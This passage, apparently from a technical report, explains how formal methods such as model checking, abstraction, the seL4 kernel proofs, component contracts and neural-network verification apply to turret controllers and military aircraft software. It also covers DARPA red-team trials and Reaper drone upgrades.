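For the turret rule, the same procedure would delete the bearing, because in the lock design neither firing nor turning depends on it. It would keep the speed reading, because the drive program uses it to determine when to release the lock.

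### Seven intervals instead of a pressure

Five of the 55 variables were still real numbers. However, apart from one subtraction, the panel's software never used the exact pressure. It only compared it with fixed values. One definition compared the selected reading with 9.2 and 14.8, and another treated a sensor as failed if it read below 1.8 or above 21.0. Property 1 adds 7.7 and 15.3. These six numbers divide the scale into seven intervals:

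| Interval | Reading (psi) | Safe under Property 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.8 | no |
| 1 | 1.8 to 7.7 | no |
| 2 | above 7.7, up to 9.2 | yes |
| 3 | between 9.2 and 14.8 | yes |
| 4 | 14.8 to just under 15.3 | yes |
| 5 | 15.3 to 21.0 | no |
| 6 | above 21.0 | no |

The comparisons give the same results for a reading of 10 psi as for 14 psi, so the model only has to record that the reading is in interval 3. The two sensors together now have 49 combinations instead of infinitely many. The second half of Property 1 becomes "1 < *a* < 5 or 1 < *b* < 5", where *a* and *b* are now interval numbers. The group replaced the real numbers by hand, but the procedure is mechanical enough for a program to do.

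The turret's speed needs only two intervals, because the controller compares it only with the threshold of 0.05 degrees per second.

### Why a smaller model can raise a false alarm

Replacing a model with a smaller one is called abstraction. The abstraction is sound if a property that holds in the small model is certain to hold in the large one. Heitmeyer and colleagues establish this with a map that assigns each state of the large model to a state of the small one. The map has to meet three conditions:

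- Every starting state of the large model maps to a starting state of the small one.
- Every step of the large model maps to a step that the small one allows.
- Every violation of the original property maps to a violation of the small model's version of it.

Suppose the large model has a run that ends in a violation. Mapping each state in that run to the small model produces a run that also ends in a violation. So if the small model has no such run, the large one has none either.

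A model in which the turret stops instantly fails this test as an abstraction of a gun whose turret coasts, because nothing in the model corresponds to a shot fired while the turret is coasting.

An abstraction is complete if it is sound and the small model also satisfies the property whenever the large one does. Without completeness, the small model may allow runs that the large one does not. The model checker can then raise a false alarm by reporting a violation that cannot happen in the large model.

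The panel's one subtraction created this risk. A yes-or-no variable depended on the difference between the two pressure readings, and the intervals do not determine that difference. Two readings in interval 3 might be equal or 5 psi apart. The group let the variable be true or false at random, and the model checker explored both. This is sound because it keeps every real run, but it also adds some impossible ones. For example, if the variable were true only for differences above 6 psi, it could never be true with both readings in interval 3, yet the model checker would still explore that case. A more careful version allows only the values the two intervals permit.

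The intervals themselves cause no false alarms as long as a reading can move, in one or more steps, from any value in an interval to any other value in the same interval. Every sequence of steps in the small model then has a matching sequence in the large one, possibly with a few extra small changes in pressure.

### Five steps to an unsafe valve

The group gave the reduced model to Spin, a model checker that examines states one at a time. Spin found a violation of Property 1 in less than 30 seconds.

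The counterexample has five steps, each of which changes one input. In two of them, a pressure reading rises into interval 5. In another, the sensor on the vent valve reports that the valve is open when it is shut. By the end, the software has commanded the valve to open although both pressure readings are too high.

The abstraction might not have been complete, so the group had to rule out a false alarm. They replaced interval 5 with a reading of 18.0 psi and ran the five steps through a simulator of the full specification, which reported the same violation. Safety engineers familiar with the panel confirmed that the fault was real.

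Spin also found many other ways to violate the property. Some are improbable because they require the valve sensor and both pressure sensors to fail. Others require only that the valve sensor fail while the pressure is at a dangerous level.

In the counterexample, each reading jumps from 12 to 18 psi in one step, which looks unrealistic. The contractor's draft set no limit on how fast most inputs could change, and the group added none because they wanted to stay close to the original. The missing limit made no difference here, since the pressure could rise by the same amount over several minutes. In another case, a missing limit could cause a false alarm that the simulator would not expose, because it runs the same specification. Someone who knows the equipment would have to notice that the jump is physically impossible.

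### The cost and limits of the panel study

The journal paper reports that translating the draft, correcting errors, and finding and confirming the violation took "slightly more than one person-week". In *SCR*, a companion paper about the tools, Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues give a figure of one person-month, but this includes building a working prototype of the panel. Heitmeyer's slides list about five person-weeks, three of them for a realistic simulator display that operators could try out. The display accounts for most of the gap, but the remaining two weeks or so for translation and analysis are still somewhat more than the journal paper's figure, and none of the three sources explains the difference.

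Even five weeks is a short time for a document of this size. But the conditions were favourable, because the contractor had already written most of the requirements as formal statements, and the tools were used by the people who had built them.

The study found a fault in a draft specification, but it did not show that the finished program was safe. The group reported a model-checking result for only one of the six properties, and programmers could still introduce new faults when turning a corrected specification into code. The model also assumes that the software finishes responding to one input before the next arrives. In a real program, a signal can arrive between a check and the action that depends on it, which is how the first turret design failed. The panel was also not autonomous. Operators worked its switches, and a separate launch control system determined when to launch.

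Heitmeyer and colleagues judged that model checking was better at finding errors in large specifications than at proving their absence. A search for errors can stop at the first one, while a proof has to cover every reachable state. They recommended using model checking first to find errors, and theorem proving afterwards.

Airbus's experience shows how much harder the second task can be. In *Model Checking Flight Control Systems*, Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues describe a check of the A380's ground spoilers, panels on the wing that reduce lift after landing. The spoilers must not extend in flight, a rule much like the one for the turret. Airbus's first round of tests missed a flaw in an early version of the design, and only later laboratory tests revealed it. A model checker found the flaw within minutes to hours, along with a second way it could occur.

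The corrected version was harder to verify, and the first attempts never finished. The engineers then stated additional facts about intermediate variables, proved them separately and gave them to the model checker as assumptions. With these, the tool proved the property in about 48 hours on a desktop computer with 256 megabytes of memory.

The main difficulty was the counters the design used to measure time. A turret controller also needs a counter. If it reads the speed every 10 milliseconds and requires it to stay below the threshold for a tenth of a second, it has to count from zero to ten, which multiplies the number of combinations by 11.

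In another Airbus trial, on 135 detailed requirements for the A400M, model checking took two to three times as long as testing and was no better at finding errors. Bochot and colleagues suspect that the requirements were too similar to the design. A property that restates the design will usually match it even where the design is wrong. Property 1 was more useful because it described a result, a valve that stays shut at unsafe pressures, while the contractor's statements described how to compute each signal.

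### Searching whole sets of states at once

Another remedy is to leave the model as it is and check sets of states instead of individual states. A symbolic model checker describes each set with a formula. The turret's invariant, for example, describes five states. Adding the bearing to the model raises that number to 1,800 without making the formula longer.

The tool begins with a formula for the set of starting states. It computes a formula for the states reachable in one more step, adds those states to the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. If no state in the final set violates the property, the property holds for runs of any length.

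Many tools store these formulas as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that branch on one variable at a time. A diagram's size depends on how complicated the formula is, and arithmetic can make it enormous. Heitmeyer and colleagues describe work on an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which one or two integer variables were enough to make the diagrams that large.

Bounded search avoids the diagrams by considering only runs up to a chosen length *k*. It makes a separate copy of every variable for each step and combines them into one large formula:

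start(*s*₀) and step(*s*₀, *s*₁) and … and step(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) and (bad(*s*₀) or … or bad(*s*ₖ))

The formula is true of any run that begins in a starting state, takes only permitted steps and includes a violation. The tool passes it to a SAT (satisfiability) solver, a program that searches for values that make a yes-or-no formula true. If the solver finds such values, they are the counterexample. If it proves that there are none, no run of up to *k* steps violates the property.

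This does not rule out a fault at step *k* + 1. The first turret design took four steps to fail, so a bounded search with *k* = 3 would have found no fault. The error in Amazon's copying protocol took 35 steps to reach, and the counterexamples for the ground spoilers were between 50 and 160 cycles long.

*Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes a project that had to accept this limitation when checking a BMW control system for automated driving. The system has to switch to the right backup mode after any one or two failures. The model had 69 state variables, and 42 possible failures gave 42 + 42 × 42 = 1,806 cases to check. With decision diagrams, some cases exhausted the computer's memory or ran for hours without finishing. Limiting the check to 70 steps brought the time for each specification below 15 minutes, and all 1,806 cases took about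 30 hours on 40 processor cores.

Each step represents 10 milliseconds, so 70 steps cover 0.7 seconds of operation. The group chose this limit because the system settles into normal operation after 15 steps, and they let failures begin only within a limited period after that, leaving enough time for the switch to a backup mode. But they concede that the 70-step bound could make the result unsound.

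A bounded search becomes a full proof if *k* steps are enough to reach every reachable state. Four steps are enough for the first turret design. Fritzsch and colleagues note that this number is very hard to compute for larger systems. SAT solvers can also prove properties for runs of any length if someone supplies an inductive invariant, because they then need to examine only a single step.

### The sizes that tools handle today

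Model checkers can now search hundreds of millions of states individually. The largest check in *EPIC* (2026), which presents a protocol for combining data inside a computer network, covered 439 million distinct states and took 146 minutes on a 75-core workstation. In that model, each client sent only three packets and the network lost at most one. The check of a simpler operation in the same protocol covered 448,000 states and took nine seconds.

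Adding 25 independent yes-or-no signals to the turret's lock design would produce about 403 million combinations, nearly as many as in that largest check. The Navy panel had 174 yes-or-no variables, so searching it state by state would probably still be impossible without first removing most of them.

Sensors and numerical values quickly increase the number of states to check. *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with TLA and Information Leakage Control* (Huang, Varshney and Willcox, 2024) checks the software that keeps a computer model of a drone up to date with the drone's sensor readings. The software was greatly simplified for the check. The condition of the drone's structure is a whole number from 0 to 100, each sensor is off by at most one point, and a manoeuvre does either one point of damage or none. A basic version still took about 15 hours to check, and a version with three sensors,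 which had 42 million states, took two days.

Some of the best reductions in the number of states come from the way a controller runs. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for behaviour trees, which many robots use to choose their next action. The robot works through the tree from the top at regular intervals, called ticks. If each visit to a node counts as a step, a tree with 100 nodes can need more than 100 steps per tick. BehaVerify treats the whole tick as one step. In one comparison, this reduced the number of reachable states from about 4 million (2²²) to about 66,000 (2¹⁶), and the number of possible combinations from 2⁵¹ to 2⁴⁰. The tool also found a previously unreported fault in how a drone controller prioritised a low battery.

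The saving depends on assuming that the surroundings do not change during a tick. For a turret, this assumption could hide the fault an engineer is looking for. If the controller checks the motion sensor and releases the shot in the same tick, the model cannot represent the turret starting to turn between the check and the shot.

Bounded search can cover far more situations than any list of states. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues checked a drone's fixed rules for flying to a destination while avoiding obstacles and no-fly zones. They gave the solver a range of possible obstacle positions and sizes and had it search for any arrangement and flight that would break the mission's requirements. The ranges they labelled safe allow about 26,000 combinations of position and size for one obstacle and more than 10¹⁷ for four.

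The solver was nonetheless fast. On the largest grid, with 125 cells along each side, the slowest completed search took 16.4 seconds with four obstacles and four no-fly zones. On a 100-cell grid, the solver proved that two obstacles and two zones within the safe ranges could not cause a violation in 30 steps. With ranges closer to the drone's route, it found a no-fly zone across the flight path in 0.41 seconds.

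The safe result is less impressive than the number of arrangements suggests, because the safe ranges were defined to keep obstacles away from the route. The model also checks the drone's position only at grid points, so a drone could clip the corner of a building between two points and still pass.

Most of these reductions depend on someone choosing a good abstraction, which can still take manual work. *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification* (2026) reports a direct search of a simple communication protocol that had not finished after an hour, using settings chosen to make the search infeasible. With a smaller model built by hand, the remaining proof steps took less than a second each. But the researchers also had to define how the two models correspond, which determines whether the result holds for the original protocol.

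## Proving a small part of a large system

Haugh and colleagues measured a project's size by its development effort as well as its state space. A proof written with a theorem prover does not need to refer to most of a large state space, just as the turret proof does not refer to the bearing, but someone still has to write it.

The best record of the effort this takes comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel built in Australia. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls how programs use memory, the processor and devices. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as specified. The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4. It was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code proved. It took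 11 person-years, plus another nine for tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. The 11 person-years work out to roughly three lines of proved code per person per working day.

Most of this effort went into establishing invariants. The turret lock needs one, but seL4 needed more than 150, many complex and most interrelated. Proving that the detailed design matched the specification took eight of the 11 person-years, and 80 per cent of that time went into invariants. Proving that the C code matched the design took less than three person-years.

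Tests and student projects had found 16 defects in the kernel's C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many of these 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

It is hard to say whether conventional methods would have been cheaper. Klein and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for certifying software at a high security level, which would come to $87 million for seL4. But on its statistics page, the group uses $1,000 per line for the same comparison.

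The seL4 proof has kept growing as the developers added features and proved more properties. *Modernizing Software Verification*, a set of slides by Christianson from a US Air Force software group, gives about 10,000 lines of code and 900,000 lines of proof. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the code at 10,000 to 12,000 lines and the proof at "well over a million". Heiser helped design the kernel, so the Air Force figure for the proof is probably a little out of date.

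Heiser also writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A program with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would then take 100 times the effort, or 1,100 person-years. Dividing it into ten independent modules would reduce this to 110 person-years. Heiser calls this saving highly optimistic, because the ten specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than the original.

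Language models that write proofs have greatly reduced the effort of proving software correct, but people still have to decide what each part of the software should do. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and a weapon's computer may well run one for its video, maps and radio. Developers therefore usually prove only a small critical part and prevent everything else from interfering with it.

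### How a kernel keeps programs apart

The proof of the turret lock assumes that only the gun and drive programs change the lock. On a computer without memory protection, any program can write to any address. Faulty map software could write 0 (free) into the lock byte while the turret is turning, and the gun could then fire. The proof of `Start_Firing` would still be correct, but one of its assumptions would be false.

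seL4 runs each program in its own partition, with its own memory. The processor checks every memory access against tables that only the kernel can change. To use a page of memory, a device or a channel to another program, a program must hold a capability, which is an unforgeable token for that particular access. Without a capability for the lock's memory, the map software has no way to write to it. seL4 does little else, which keeps it small. Drivers, file systems and networking all run in partitions outside it, and engineers call a kernel of this kind a microkernel.

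The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes proofs that the kernel's C code behaves only as specified, so the kernel cannot crash or loop forever. On some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the machine code matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that a program cannot change another program's data without authorisation, interfere with its access to resources or learn its secrets. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Proofcraft completed these isolation proofs for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026.

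Isolation also depends on how engineers configure the system. If the configuration gives the map software write access to the lock, the kernel will let that software change the lock. A verified program can set up the partitions from a written description when the computer starts, but engineers still have to write the description correctly.

The proofs also depend on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as specified. About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm), 1,200 lines of start-up code and the routines that manage the processor's caches must also be correct. Heiser adds that the proofs cover only a single processor core.

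Experience suggests that these assumptions are where to look for faults. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fix for a possible kernel crash during cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm processors. The next major release fixed more faults in code outside the proofs, including several that Anthropic had reported. An attacker would presumably look for faults in the same unverified code.

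### The turret lock in its own partition

On seL4, the gun and drive programs could become procedures in a single controller program with its own partition. The rest of the weapon's software would run in other partitions:

| Partition | What it can use besides its own memory |
|---|---|
| Controller | the firing circuit, the turret motor and the speed sensor |
| Target selector | a channel for sending requests to the controller |
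| Linux virtual machine (video, maps, radio) | the camera, the network card and a channel to the selector |

A virtual machine is a simulated computer on which an ordinary operating system can run unchanged.

Engineers can describe such a layout in a short text file. Christianson's slides include one for a blinking light, which lists the memory available to the light program and the timer program and the single channel between them. Each program waits for an event, handles it, and waits for the next. A turret controller built this way would finish handling one request before starting another, so no other request could be handled between the time it checks the lock and the time it changes it.

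An attacker who takes over the whole Linux machine cannot change the lock or close the firing circuit as long as the kernel's assumptions hold, because only the controller has the capabilities to do so. But the attacker can alter the video that goes to the selector, which might then ask the controller to fire at a bus. If the turret is at rest and the lock is free, the controller fires without breaking the turret rule.

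The Linux machine could also use so much processor time that the controller runs late. This would not break the turret rule, but the gun might miss its deadline or not fire at all. Heiser describes a version of seL4 that gives each program a time budget, for example two microseconds in every ten for a network driver. Proofcraft has proved that version's code correct on RISC-V processors, and the proof for 64-bit Arm is in progress.

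The speed sensor's driver also needs to run in the controller's partition. If it ran on the Linux machine, an attacker could fake a reading of zero and make the controller release the lock in the middle of a turn.

Devices such as network cards and cameras are a more serious danger because they often write directly into memory, bypassing the processor's checks. A faulty driver could make the network card overwrite the lock or the kernel. The proofs assume that this never happens, so the seL4 Foundation says that drivers for such devices must be verified too. Some computers have hardware that limits which memory a device can reach.

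Drivers can be small enough to verify. Heiser gives the example of a 569-line Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. The Linux driver for the same device has 4,775 lines. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the company Galois has verified an existing Ethernet driver in C for a deployed system. Galois based its model of the device on the data sheet, so the proof depends on the data sheet being right.

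Heiser also mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits in nearby cells flip. Such a flip could change the lock without any program writing to it, and a proof about software cannot rule it out.

Isolating software in a partition does not correct mistakes within that software. In April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter jet, crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot running alone in a partition could have made the same mistake.

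### Contracts between the selector, the drive and the gun

When parts of a system can affect each other only through known channels, engineers can prove properties of each part on its own and then check that the parts fit together. Each part has a contract, as a procedure in SPARK does. Here the contract states what the part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs.

*Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation* (Hardin, 2025) gives a small example from AGREE, a tool for checking such contracts. One component assumes an input below 10 and guarantees an output below 18. The next assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below 38. Anything below 18 is also below 20, so the first component's output meets the second's assumption. An engineer can therefore show that an input below 10 always produces a final output below 38 without knowing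 how either component works.

For the turret, suppose that the gun stands on a range where it may fire only between bearings of 30° and 150°. Whether it does so depends on the target selector, the drive and the gun:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Target selector | nothing | every bearing it orders is between 32° and 148° |
| Drive | every ordered bearing is between 0° and 180° | while it reports "ready", the turret is at rest within 1° of the ordered bearing |
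| Gun | while the drive reports "ready", the turret is at rest within 1.5° of the ordered bearing | it fires only while the drive reports "ready", and every shot leaves within 2° of the ordered bearing |

The gun's guarantee allows for up to half a degree of error in the gun itself. While the gun holds the lock, the drive does not move or accept a new bearing, so a "ready" report stays true until the shot has left the barrel.

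The engineer first checks each assumption against the guarantee it relies on. Bearings from 32° to 148° are within the drive's range of 0° to 180°, and an error of at most 1° is within the 1.5° limit in the gun's assumption. The engineer then checks that the guarantees together imply the rule for the whole system. A shot's bearing is at least 32° − 2° = 30° and at most 148° + 2° = 150°, so every shot stays within the permitted sector.

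Checking the parts separately can greatly reduce the number of states to search. If the selector has 10,000 states, the drive 5,000 and the gun 200, the combined system has up to 10 billion. The three parts have only 15,200 states in total when checked separately, although the tool has to try every input that the assumptions allow in each state. Comparing the contracts takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

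Contracts sometimes depend on each other. The drive's contract might assume that the gun never takes the lock during a turn, while the gun's contract assumes that the drive never takes it during a shot. Induction over time can prove both contracts without circular reasoning. If both guarantees hold at the start, and each holds at the next step whenever the other has held at every step so far, then neither can be the first to fail.

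The selector's guarantee would be hard to prove if the selector were a neural network. The designer can instead add a few lines of ordinary code that discard any bearing outside 32° to 148° before it reaches the drive. The guarantee then holds regardless of what the network produces, and only those few lines need a proof. The filter does not prevent the network from choosing a bad target within the sector.

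Suppose the manufacturer switches to a cheaper drive that guarantees only that it will stop within 1.8° of the ordered bearing. The drive and the gun still satisfy their own contracts, but the gun's contract assumes an error of at most 1.5°. A contract checker would report a counterexample in which the selector orders 148°, the turret stops at 149.8°, and the drive reports "ready". With the gun's half-degree error, the shot could leave at 150.3°, outside the permitted sector. Rewriting the gun's contract to assume 1.8° and guarantee 2.3° removes the mismatch, but the selector must then order only bearings between 32.3° and 147.7°.

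Hardin notes that people without training in formal methods can find such counterexamples hard to understand. His team is using language models to analyse the counterexamples and suggest repairs, and a model checker rejects any repair that does not work.

A checker cannot find a mismatch that the contracts do not express. If the selector measures bearings from north and the drive measures them from the front of the mount, the values still satisfy both contracts and the check succeeds. On a mount that faces east, every shot would be 90° off. In a keynote abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit, Anjana Rajan makes the general point that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". The checker would find this particular fault if someone thought to state the reference direction in both contracts.

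### Trials on military aircraft

US defence programmes have tried these methods on real aircraft and their computers. The trials concern isolation and cyber security, so they do not show that a weapon's decisions to fire are right.

The best-known trials come from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which, according to Albon, ran from 2012 to 2016. It began with a small quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. At first, a red team (hackers working for the programme) easily broke into the helicopter's computer system and took over its flight-control computer. Other researchers then rebuilt parts of the software with formal methods and divided it into partitions.

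DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* reports that the red team then had six weeks to break in again and failed. DARPA next gave the team access to the partition that ran the camera, and they could not break out of it. They failed again while two test pilots were flying the helicopter. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack a drone running seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

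The camera trial is the most informative because it tested the isolation as well as the outer defences. However, it showed only that one team failed to break out in a limited time, and the agency that funded the work reported the result. The proof is a better reason to expect future attackers to fail, provided that its assumptions hold on the helicopter.

With control of the camera partition, the hackers could probably still have changed the picture. On a weapon that uses a camera to find its targets, a changed picture could determine what it fires at. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) argue in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* that the US Army should adopt formal methods widely, but they acknowledge that large neural networks give adversaries new ways to corrupt data feeds.

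A more recent project, INSPECTA, led by Collins Aerospace with DARPA funding, applies seL4 to software for small drones launched from aircraft. The company's RapidEdge software takes a goal from an operator, coordinates several drones and issues guidance commands such as airspeed and bank. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that the team ran this software without modification in a virtual machine on seL4. The test used a real development board but simulated the aircraft and its payload. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones, and its flight behaviour matched an earlier flight demonstration.

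Running old software unchanged matters to defence companies, which have far too much of it to rewrite. But the demonstration mainly showed that RapidEdge still works on seL4. RapidEdge's mission management, collision avoidance and autopilot link were all designed to run in the same virtual machine, where the kernel does not isolate them from one another. RapidEdge also needs several processor cores to perform as intended, and seL4's multicore support was still under development. Two of its applications did not fit on the single available core, so the team ran them outside seL4.

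Cofer's *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* describes a plan to keep older code in virtual machines, move selected critical components out of them and verify those components' most important properties. By September 2026, the project team was applying its contract tools to RapidEdge, according to the seL4 Summit abstracts. The tools can now also generate code that checks the contracts of individual components and of the whole system while it runs.

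The largest planned test involves the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that the US Air Force already flies. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (17 June 2025) announced that the Air Force would use formal tools on the Reaper's software over about 24 months. The project aims to improve security and shorten the testing of software upgrades, which typically takes 12 to 18 months. Unlike the seL4 projects, it starts with an analysis of existing code. DARPA says its tools can generate validated models directly from such code. The BAE Systems group found no tool that could do this for its electronic warfare software.

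Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* reports that the tools will first analyse past versions of the Reaper's software, from the user interface to the flight-control commands. The Air Force wants to show that the tools find more flaws than conventional testing did, which is a sensible comparison because the earlier test results are already known. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office responsible, said that a skilled, well-resourced adversary could "probably still break in", but that it would be much harder.

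A red team is due to attack the software after the retrofit, according to MilitarySpot's *DARPA calls on industry to assist with DOD cybersecurity*. In April 2026, DARPA's programme page, *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, still listed only aims and gave no results for the Reaper. On the original schedule, the project would finish around the middle of 2027.

The Reaper may not stay in service as long as the Air Force expected when the project began. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the Air Force lost dozens of the drones in the war with Iran and now wants a cheaper successor much sooner. Oren Edwards, the Air Force engineer responsible for the Reaper, said in 2025 that later programmes would also benefit from the work. If the successor arrives quickly, the tools may be more useful for it than for the Reaper.

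## What can be proved about a neural network in the weapon

A few lines of ordinary code can keep the target selector's orders within the permitted sector even if the selector is a neural network. To prove anything about which target the network picks inside that sector, or about the label a perception network gives a vehicle in a camera image, engineers have to analyse the network itself.

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, using thousands or millions of parameters, which are numbers set by training. The inputs might be pixel brightnesses, or the distance and speed of a vehicle. The outputs are usually scores, one for each label or action, and the label or action with the best score is chosen. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the usual form of the verification problem. Given a network *f*, a region *P* of inputs and a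 region *Q* of outputs, the problem is to decide whether every input in *P* produces an output in *Q*, written *f*(*P*) ⊆ *Q*. For the selector, *P* could be every situation in which a friendly vehicle is within five degrees of the line of fire, and *Q* could be every output in which "hold fire" has the best score.

### A network with two units

Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of weighted sums, which are easy to analyse. The difficulty comes from the functions applied to those sums. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

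ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A unit is active if its input is positive and inactive if its input is negative. At exactly zero, its output is the same whether it is treated as active or inactive.

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is never more than 3. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value at each stage. Both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and *y* lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent. The first reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1, and the second only when *x*₂ is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 on the same input.

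The engineer can recover it by splitting the problem according to which units are active:

| First unit | Second unit | *y* equals | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| inactive | active | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

In each case, *y* is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. The true maximum is 2, so the property holds. However, each additional unit can double the number of cases, so there can be up to 2ⁿ cases for *n* units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

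### Why the worst case is hard

A cleverer method might avoid the doubling for many networks, but probably not for all. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that finding an input that violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. If so, no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size unless P = NP, which few experts expect.

Their argument turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or *c*", in which some variables may be negated. The task is to find values that make every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate a clause:

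1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

For each clause, the result is 1 if at least one of the three variables is true, and 0 if none is. A negated variable goes in as 1 − *a* instead of *a*. The network adds up the results for all *m* clauses, and the total is *m* only if every clause is true. A tool that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach *m* could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

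Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired two gaps in this proof. One concerned inputs between 0 and 1, which do not correspond to true or false. The other concerned the requirement that a proposed solution to an NP problem be quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed checking the violating input itself, but had not shown that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which units are active. Given that list, the network becomes linear, as in each row of the table, and a standard method can quickly determine whether a violating input exists.

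Verification remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* proves that it stays hard for any input region, however small, that has some width in every direction.

Proving that no violating input exists is the complement of finding one, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies it as coNP-complete, even for networks only four units wide. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may be enormously long.

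### Tighter bounds and fewer cases

These results concern the worst case, and many networks are much easier. Modern tools first try to avoid splitting by using better bounds than intervals. When *z* lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(*z*) is never above the straight line *z*/2 + 1. Using this line for both units of the small network gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two *x*₂ terms cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, preserve the connection between the units. This proves that *y* is at most 3 without splitting.

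The lines are not tight enough to prove that *y* is at most 2.5, so a tool would have to split on one of the units. If the first unit is inactive, *y* equals the second ReLU, which intervals already limit to 2, so that case is settled. If the first unit is active, the lines still allow values up to 3, so the tool splits again on the second unit and finds a maximum of 2 in both cases. The proof takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, settling one case early can eliminate a vast number of others.

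This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. The best-known tool that uses it, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds through the whole network on a graphics processor, tightens them by adjusting their slopes, and includes the conditions from earlier splits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a later addition that discards parts of the input region already known to be safe. This addition cut running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

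The following year's competition included SuperSimple, a tool that shows how much splitting contributes because it searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, but never splits. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it proved 544 properties in the main part of the competition, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of the gap may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

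### Collision avoidance in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested their tool, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for aircraft computers with little memory. The prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together needed less than three megabytes.

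Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Earlier checks of the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many leave gaps between the tested inputs.

One property required that a network never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved it for 42 networks in 7.8 hours, or about 11 minutes each. A second property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the units before the bounds determined the rest.

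Reluplex also found a real fault when, after 11 hours, it returned an input for which one network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A different property failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable and the property had been too strict.

### What the tools solved in 2026

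The 2026 competition used the same ten ACAS Xu properties, which make 186 cases across the 45 networks. Three tools solved every case within the 116-second limit, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. α,β-CROWN solved many of the cases in about two seconds each.

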